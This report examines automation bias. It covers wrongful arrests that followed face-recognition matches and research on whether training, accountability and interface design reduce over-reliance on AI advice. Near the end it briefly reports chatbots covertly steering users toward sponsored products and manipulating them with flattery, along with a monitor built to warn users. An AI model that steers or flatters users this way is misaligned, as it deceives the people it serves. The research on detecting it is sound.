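In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The ACLU of Florida complaint describes what followed. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The face was blurry, partly in shadow and at an angle. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through FACES and reported a 93% match with Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away.

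The investigating officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer said he was convinced that Dillon was the man. In January 2024 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police then did no work on the case for six months, until the investigating officer applied for a warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

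| Check | What happened, according to the complaint |
| --- | --- |
| Use the clearest image | The police searched with photos of a screen instead of a copy of the footage |
| Ask about other candidates | The officer apparently never asked how many faces the search returned or how they scored |
| Look for earlier visits | The manager called the culprit a regular customer, but the officer did not review older footage |
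| Trace the food order | The police did not request payment or app records |
| Compare the scar | The officer did not check the footage for it |
| Ask the victim | Nobody showed the girl any photographs |
| Check Dillon's cars | Licence-plate cameras in the county had recorded neither car, but the warrant application left this out |

This is Dillon's side of the case. If it is accurate, the police mostly failed to look for evidence, but the officer also went ahead despite having the licence-plate result and Dillon's denial. That resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Neither the result nor the denial proved Dillon innocent, since cameras miss cars and guilty people also deny crimes, but the judge never got to weigh them.

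The department's policy already treated matches as only investigative leads but, according to the complaint, did not specify what officers had to do to corroborate one. Biometric Update reports that Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters has said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a match alone as grounds for arrest.

### Jalil Richardson and the stolen car

In April 2025 a Jacksonville man discovered that a car he had bought in a supermarket car park was stolen. The seller had given him a fake Georgia ID. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, a deputy used face recognition on the security video and the fake ID and got an 85% match with Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from a lineup, and a warrant followed.

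Richardson learned of the warrant in early 2026, when he called the police to his home about something else and they arrested him. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 50 in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. He says investigators never contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. His employer's time sheets showed that he was at work nearly 400 miles away when the thief sold the car. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence before prosecutors dropped the charges in May. By then Richardson had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

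The sheriff's office replies that the software only suggested a suspect, and that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, which gave them a much better look than a glance across a restaurant. But both chose from lineups that included the lookalike the software had suggested, so the resemblance could have misled them both. A phone call to Richardson's employer would have been more useful than a second witness.

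### A fake ID in Fargo

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, although part of that time involved unrelated probation matters. West Fargo police had run the photo from a suspect's fake ID through their own software, which returned Lipps as a possible match. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photos of the suspect, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. The software may have correctly identified the person pictured on the ID, but that would not show who was carrying it.

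MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that West Fargo's detectives did not think they had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's detectives sent their case to a prosecutor, and both the prosecutor and a judge found probable cause. The police timeline in Coen (2026), *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, shows that the case failed quickly once someone investigated. A detective learned on 5 December 2025 that Lipps was in custody, interviewed her two weeks later, and agreed to her release within days. Her lawyer had bank records that placed her in Tennessee.

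KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that Zibolski, the police chief at the time, found no malicious conduct and suggested "maybe a lack of knowledge". If so, the detectives were naive operators who did not know what the search had compared. Lipps's lawsuit makes the more serious allegation that the police knew a match was not enough and ignored the risk. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies her allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit.

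### How common such arrests are

In January 2025 the *Washington Post* published the widest investigation so far. According to Biometric Update, the *Post*'s reporters identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records. The records from 17 of those were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime.

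That is about two-thirds of the departments with detailed records, but it does not show what share of their arrests lacked evidence. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty. Still, the finding shows that officers widely disregard the rule that a match is only a lead.

The *Post* also examined eight wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that the police failed to check alibis in six of them and to collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and contradictory evidence in two. The police therefore failed to gather evidence more often than they ignored it, though some of the mismatches they overlooked were obvious. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), note that one woman was eight months pregnant and that one man was eight inches taller than the suspect.

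Seven of the eight people in the *Post*'s cases were Black. Most face-recognition programs misidentify people with darker skin more often, although the most accurate ones now show very small differences in government tests, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests in April 2026, and Richardson's was the 15th. Two more have since come to light. In one, police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. In November a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In the other, Jacksonville officers arrested a 38-year-old father, whom Payne (2026)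 calls Nick in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

Lists differ mainly because cases surface slowly. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Prosecutors often don't have to tell defendants that software identified them. Compilers also have to decide whether to include disputed cases. Yu and Wessler leave out Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. Lynch says that FACES produced a false match, but the courts denied him the records he needed to challenge it. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner may never appear on any list, so 17 is a minimum.

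### Experiments on choosing a face

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people judge the results of a face recognition search. Participants compared a passport photo with similar faces that the software had found and decided whether any showed the same person. Students were wrong more than half the time when the photos showed adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate but were still wrong roughly three times in ten. Daily practice may not have helped the passport officers because they seldom found out about their mistakes.

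Other experiments tested whether the software's verdict changes how people judge faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the two faces in each pair were (*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, 2020). Some saw a label stating that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they attributed the judgment to a computer or a person. They didn't affect how well volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match. Telling people to look harder may therefore do little, because the volunteers were already examining the faces.

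In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) gave people advice from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The advice improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on face pairs that most people find easy, and overruled many of its right answers.

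In a 2025 experiment on match scores, volunteers compared a culprit's face with the faces of three candidates, which researchers had randomly given high, medium or low scores. They tended to rate the candidate with the high score as the most similar, and wrongly identified that candidate most often. A sergeant who tells another officer that a photograph is a "93% match" may therefore change how that officer sees it.

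These volunteers couldn't check alibis, so the experiments don't predict how often police arrest the wrong person. But they do show that an officer's visual comparison, the only confirmation police had in Williams's case, is a poor substitute for other evidence.

### Edited photographs and celebrity lookalikes

Police have also searched with images that do not show the suspect's real face. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology documented this in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). In 2017 a security camera in New York filmed a man who had apparently stolen beer from a shop, but the picture was too poor to produce a useful match. Detectives thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. They chose a candidate from the results, and officers arrested him.

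Garvie found that New York police also edited photos before running searches with them, for example by pasting a closed mouth from another person's photo over an open one. At least half a dozen departments allowed searches with artists' sketches.

These searches are examples of curious use. Pasting in a mouth adds another person's measurements, and a sketch shows an artist's interpretation of a witness's memory. The software still returns a ranked list that looks much like the list from a good photograph. Even a correct arrest would not validate the method, because a department that tries enough lookalikes will sometimes find the right person by luck.

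### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

Even when human reviewers correctly reject an AI alert, harm can follow if others don't know about their decision. In October 2025, AI software that scans security video for guns flagged a student holding a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not know it had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student.

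The reviewers dismissed the software's alert, but the cancellation reportedly did not reach everyone who had received the alert. The police responded to a report of a gun with no sign that anyone had dismissed it. Training the reviewers to be more sceptical would have made no difference.

### Detroit's rules and the fall in searches

Detroit has had three of the known wrongful arrests, including that of Robert Williams, which Green uses to argue that officials shift blame to detectives. Since 2019, Detroit police have been allowed to use face recognition only for violent crimes and home invasions. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, they also may not request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has put a similar rule into law. A Florida bill would have gone further by requiring independent grounds for suspicion before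 a lineup, but neither version received a hearing, according to Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group.

Biometric Update reports that Detroit police ran 136 face recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

Fewer searches give the police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but they do not show that officers handle each match better. None of the published lists includes a wrongful arrest in Detroit since 2023. But even if one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have a 69% chance of producing none. The number of searches was also already falling before the settlement. The warrant rule is still promising because it stops police from going from a match to a lineup to an arrest, as they did with Dillon and Richardson. Nobody has measured how many crimes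 went unsolved because officers searched less.

### Leads that solve crimes

Supporters argue that face recognition gives detectives a name when they would otherwise have none. In 2019 James O'Neill, then New York's police commissioner, wrote that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the year before, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests, about one for every seven requests. But the figures don't show how many of those arrests led to convictions, or how many of these people the police would have found anyway.

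*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), a study of 268 cities by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, linked adoption of the technology to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. Cities that buy the software may also change their policing in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that the software saved lives.

The known wrongful arrests are also few compared with the number of searches. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and most probably lead to no arrest. Police arrested people on mistaken identifications before they had this software, but nobody has compared wrongful arrests per case solved with and without it. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the *Post* that the software performs almost perfectly on clear photos in laboratory tests, but nobody has independently tested it as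 police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

Police departments could supply some of the missing data. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), the policy it adopted after the Lipps case, requires a monthly review of searches and how the cases turned out. If other departments did the same and published the results, researchers could count how many leads were wrong and how many of the wrong leads officers caught before making an arrest.

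## Whether training operators reduces their errors

Fargo's police chief suggested that the detectives who had Angela Lipps arrested may have lacked knowledge, and training is the obvious remedy. Some training makes people follow wrong advice from software less often, though the evidence covers only the first hours or days afterwards. Training can also make people reject good advice.

Employers use "training" to mean at least four things. A radiologist might attend a lecture on how AI systems work and fail, which should correct false beliefs about the software. They might hear a warning that doctors tend to accept wrong suggestions, which should make them watch for their own tendency to defer. An afternoon of practice with software that misses tumours should lower trust that is too high. Ten years of reading mammograms should give the radiologist an independent opinion to compare with the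 software's.

### General lessons about AI

Many users don't know that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that AI-literacy lessons could correct such misconceptions. A doctor who knew this limit of explanations would have less reason to accept a wrong diagnosis just because its explanation reads well.

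A little knowledge of AI may have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries using an aircraft-identification task like the one the West Point cadets did. They didn't train anyone, but measured how much people had heard about AI, used it and knew about it. The people least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of changing their answer after an AI's advice. That chance peaked at 29% among people with intermediate familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

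Changing an answer could also correct a mistake, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The familiarity measure also recorded little more than whether people had heard or read about AI, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions fully right. The survey gives reason to doubt that slight acquaintance with AI protects anyone, but it can't show how a training course would affect errors.

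In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read one of two texts. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while 17 read only a general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the full text followed 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference.

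The text took about four minutes to read, and an employer could probably hand out something similar as AI literacy training. Longer teaching with practical exercises may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school, in which pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, they and an untrained group solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers supplied a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out important information. Trained pupils accepted 52% of these poor prompts, while untrained pupils accepted 67%. After accepting one, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. The trained group's final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

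School timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the trained pupils may already have been better at science. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. A poor prompt usually produces a vague or incomplete answer, which is easier to notice than a confident wrong diagnosis.

AI literacy tests may not identify who would catch a wrong answer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but not significantly higher on the questions about recognising AI persuasion or its influence on them. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their own performance with AI less accurately. A hospital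 that certified staff by their literacy scores could therefore certify some of the most overconfident employees.

### Warnings about automation bias

The evidence for warnings is somewhat better. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

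The researchers told one group that it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told a second group that it had to. A third group also had to check, and learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and how this leads to omission and commission errors.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
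| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias significantly reduced commission errors, but ordering people to check did not. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference, nor did adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas when the aid gives no instruction, they have to keep watching the gauges without a prompt.

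*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's result, since students who had heard about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They also took the test in the same session as the warning, and the warning's effect may fade over time.

### Holding people accountable

Managers can also try to motivate people by holding them accountable for results, which has worked better with students than with pilots. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that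 was 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot to feel responsible would achieve little. The instruction may also have had no significant effect because professionals already know they are answerable.

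### Practice with a tool that fails

Training can let operators see software fail, as well as warn them that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students were trained to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid might fail. Half of them trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, while the other half trained with one that worked perfectly.

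The test was the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. At the next silent failure, three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had presumably learned from the previous one.

That is a strong argument for staging failures in training, because operators would otherwise have to learn from real ones, many of which are never discovered.

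The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with silent failures had taught students to be wary when the aid reported nothing, but not to distrust its advice. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, trainees who had been exposed to wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of every function that people will rely on.

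Training operators to spot the errors in each function is feasible for software that does two or three things. A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of functions, so practice at spotting its invented citations may not prepare an analyst to catch its arithmetic errors.

About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair did so even though they had looked at all the information they needed to prove the aid wrong. This is the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, and more practice at looking up information would not have helped these students.

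### Expertise in the task itself

Suspicion does little to help someone who can't work out the answer. When Puppart and Aru's students rejected wrong suggestions, they still got the puzzle wrong in 47 of 69 cases. Beginners in medicine face a similar problem. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, and correct explanations did not significantly help.

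People who know the task usually resist wrong advice better, as the West Point cadets and the more experienced radiologists did. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI had mislabelled, compared with 76% for people recruited online. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly on those questions, so the tutors may have been more willing to trust their own judgement rather than much better at the task.

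None of these studies assigned people to become experts. Those who stay in a job for ten years may have been more careful from the start, so some of the difference may not come from experience. Expertise is also the slowest of the four remedies, and staff can lose it if they rely on the software every day.

### Trials in which everybody had training

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest benefit on record for trained people. Qazi's team, at the Pakistani university LUMS, trained 60 physicians to use language models and then gave a randomly chosen half access to one. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial tested the effect of access, not of training. Those with access scored 71.4% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95%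 confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

Comparing the Pakistani trial with the one by Goh and colleagues does not establish that training made the difference. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians in the Goh trial, who had received no training, but these American physicians already scored 74% without the model, so they had much less room to improve. The trials also used different cases and different versions of the model. In the Pakistani trial, the model working alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even with training they did not take all of its good advice.

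The published abstract mentions no planted errors, so the result mainly shows how well physicians use a usually correct model after training. In the same team's trial with planted errors, 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from misleading physicians. The two findings are compatible because a doctor can benefit greatly from good advice and still fail to notice bad advice.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after consulting a chatbot. The rankings of 65 students improved and those of 26 got worse. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed its influence but could not reliably tell whether it had helped. Because all the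 students attended the lecture, the results don't show whether more of them would have got worse without it.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in who had the training, whether the advice was wrong and how soon the test came.

| Study | Who had the training | Wrong advice | Timing of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Nobody; the survey measured existing knowledge | Half of the advice | No training to follow up |
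| Puppart and Aru | A randomly chosen group | Half of the advice | Straight afterwards |
| Clerc and colleagues | Some classes, chosen by timetable | None planted, but half of the prompts were poor | Two days later |
| Skitka | Experimental groups with different instructions | Six wrong instructions and six missed events | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | Everyone; half also experienced failures | One wrong diagnosis and two missed faults | Same day |
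| 60-physician trial | Everyone | None reported | After the training |
| Hayden and colleagues | Everyone | None planted | After the lecture |

They also measure different skills. Training could make people better at telling good advice from bad, or just more or less willing to accept advice. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who read the short introduction accepted 81% of right suggestions and 56% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Those who read the full text accepted 63% and 49%, a gap of only 14 points. The full text made students less willing to accept suggestions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the tool were right 90% of the time, students would correctly accept or reject 77% of its suggestions after the introduction and 62% after the full text.

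The opposite shift, towards accepting more advice, can look like progress. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right in 75% of trials. More detailed displays raised the share of trials in which they correctly accepted or rejected its advice from 61.8% to 66.9%. They scored higher because they accepted more advice, and were no better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Accepting all of it would have given them a score of 75%. A course that only taught people to trust the tool would raise their scores in the same way.

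Training that makes operators more suspicious will look better in a trial that counts only errors caught, while training that makes them more trusting will look better in a trial with a good tool and no planted errors. Skitka's warning might have worked by making students more suspicious of everything, and the report does not record whether they also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions.

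### What a decisive trial would need

Armed forces and hospitals are being urged to train operators before it is known whether training reduces their errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach US Army officers, want military education to include "training against overreliance" (*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, 2026). Programmes like these would be a good place for a trial, because the organisers already decide who trains when and could retest the same people months later.

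A trial of training would randomly assign some operators to train immediately and others to train later. Before the second group trained, both groups would use the tool on cases with known answers, including some where the tool's advice was deliberately wrong. Researchers would record how often each group accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Operators would also handle some cases without advice, to show whether they did worse with the tool than without it.

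Studies of training need many more cases when the tool's error rate is realistic. Suppose untrained doctors follow half of all wrong recommendations and training cuts that to 35%. Researchers would need about 170 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool is wrong half of the time, that takes 340 cases per group. If it is wrong 2% of the time, it takes 8,500 per group, or 100 cases each for 85 doctors. Both figures would be higher in practice, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The number of cases needed probably explains why so many experiments use a tool that is often wrong.

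The retest should come after several months of ordinary use, when caution may have worn off. A hospital could mix old scans with known outcomes and planted errors into a radiologist's normal list, as long as the results could not reach a real patient's file. If the trained group caught more errors than the others in the first week but no more after six months, the hospital would need to repeat the training or rely on something else.

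## Which interface and workflow changes reduce errors

Training may wear off and employers have to repeat it for every new recruit, while a software change reaches every user and stays in place. The best evidence for changing the software comes from clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians made fewer errors once their record system began to warn them about serious problems. Designs that make people stop and think have had more mixed results, and users tend to dislike the effective ones.

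### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting a recommendation at a glance. A radiologist might have to choose a category before seeing the software's choice, wait for that choice to appear, or write down why it could be wrong.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") more than others, so the people most inclined to skip a check may benefit least.

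In a later experiment, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. None of the designs reduced the AI's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). This may be because forcing gives people time to think but no new information. If nothing on the screen contradicts a biased recommendation, a person who thinks for longer may just find more reasons to agree with it. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

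Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They asked 214 people to review five AI-written drafts, each with the plan that the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

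People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts significantly less often than people who imagined a failed step. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not support the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The statistical model also reverses two patterns in the raw scores. In the model, people who looked for assumptions did worse than the control group, and people did better on flawed drafts than on sound ones. The researchers may have coded right answers as wrong ones, in which case the model would show that people who looked for assumptions did better than the control group.

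Participants rated the two exercises together as the most helpful, but the combination did not make them significantly more accurate than the control group. An employer who chooses a safeguard by asking staff which one they find useful could easily choose one that does not improve accuracy.

Forcing also takes time on every case, including the many in which the software is right. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, the software is wrong on two of them, and forcing adds 30 seconds to each scan. If forcing raises the share of the software's errors that the radiologist catches from half to three-quarters, it prevents one error every two days and adds 100 minutes of work over that time. The extra work is worthwhile to prevent a missed tumour, but not to prevent a misfiled form.

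### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is probably the easiest form of cognitive forcing to add to an existing workflow. It also leaves a record of their initial judgment.

The disadvantage is that the advice comes late, when a doctor who has already settled on an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions made doctors significantly more accurate when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

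Suppose that showing a doctor the tool's advice first would correct ten of the doctor's errors in 100 cases and cause three new ones. If asking for the doctor's own answer before showing the advice cut both effects by two-thirds, the doctor would avoid two new errors but lose nearly seven corrections. Asking first would be better if the advice caused more errors than it corrected.

### Explanations and the effort of checking

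Explanations can make people trust software too much, although designers add them so that people can see why it gave an answer and notice when the reasons are bad. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to accept more advice even when it was wrong. *Who Does What?* cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

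Explanations of an AI's answers may both reduce and increase people's reliance on wrong advice. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced its answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and felt that it bore more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with following more wrong advice. The experiment varied only the explanations, so the links between attitudes and errors are correlations.

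Explanations may reduce overreliance on AI only when checking the AI takes less effort than doing the task unaided. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this pattern across five studies with 731 people, according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Checking a box drawn around a suspected tumour takes a radiologist less effort than reading the whole mammogram, but checking a paragraph on why the mammogram looks benign still means reading the whole image.

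In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong, Paananen and colleagues asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct mistakes in short texts. Some saw a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, some saw part of one and had to work out the rest, and some saw none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more. People can check a complete solution quickly in tasks like these, so withholding part of it probably removed useful evidence.

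### Three ways to present a diagnosis

Diagnosis is harder to check. A study of explanation formats tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI advice. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often radiologists followed a wrong first choice |
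| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation was itself right or wrong.

The researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise the model's errors holds only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone. Some of the larger gain arose because the model itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

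In the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the reasoning. This comparison excludes the cases where the format could have mattered most. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format. The study is some reason for a hospital to avoid ranked lists from a model that is often wrong, but little reason to rely on written reasoning as a safeguard.

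### Links to sources

Vasconcelos's result implies that a link should help if it takes the reader straight to the passage that supports a claim, which saves much more work than a link to a 200-page document.

A link protects only the people who click on it, though, and it may reassure everyone else, much as extra detail made Israeli personnel more willing to approve the software's proposals. Even stating clearly where advice comes from may have little effect. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, a chatbot promoted sponsored products, and fewer than one in four people noticed that it was steering them. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

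### Showing how sure the software is

Software can display its overall accuracy or its confidence in a particular answer. A radiologist can use overall accuracy to judge how wary to be in general, but not which answers to doubt. Displaying confidence in each answer can direct the radiologist's attention to the answers that most need checking.

Suppose software reads 100 scans and gets 10 wrong. It marks 20 scans as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 it misread. The radiologist can now study those 20 closely instead of all 100, but will probably check the other 80 less than before, and the software misread two of those. Uncertainty markings are also least dependable when someone uses the software out of curiosity, because it may then assign high confidence to wrong readings.

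*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which volunteers classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. One experiment tested whether how researchers described the AI's error rate made a difference. The samples, diseases and AI were all fictitious, so the volunteers had no relevant knowledge. A pathologist would have that knowledge but would also have seen many more warnings. Qazi's team has brought the idea closer to practice with the display of likely accuracy it tested on 72 physicians.

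### Warnings and neutral wording

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about attempts to steer them, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings shown as the steering happened cut this to 53.7%, while a briefing beforehand did not significantly reduce it.

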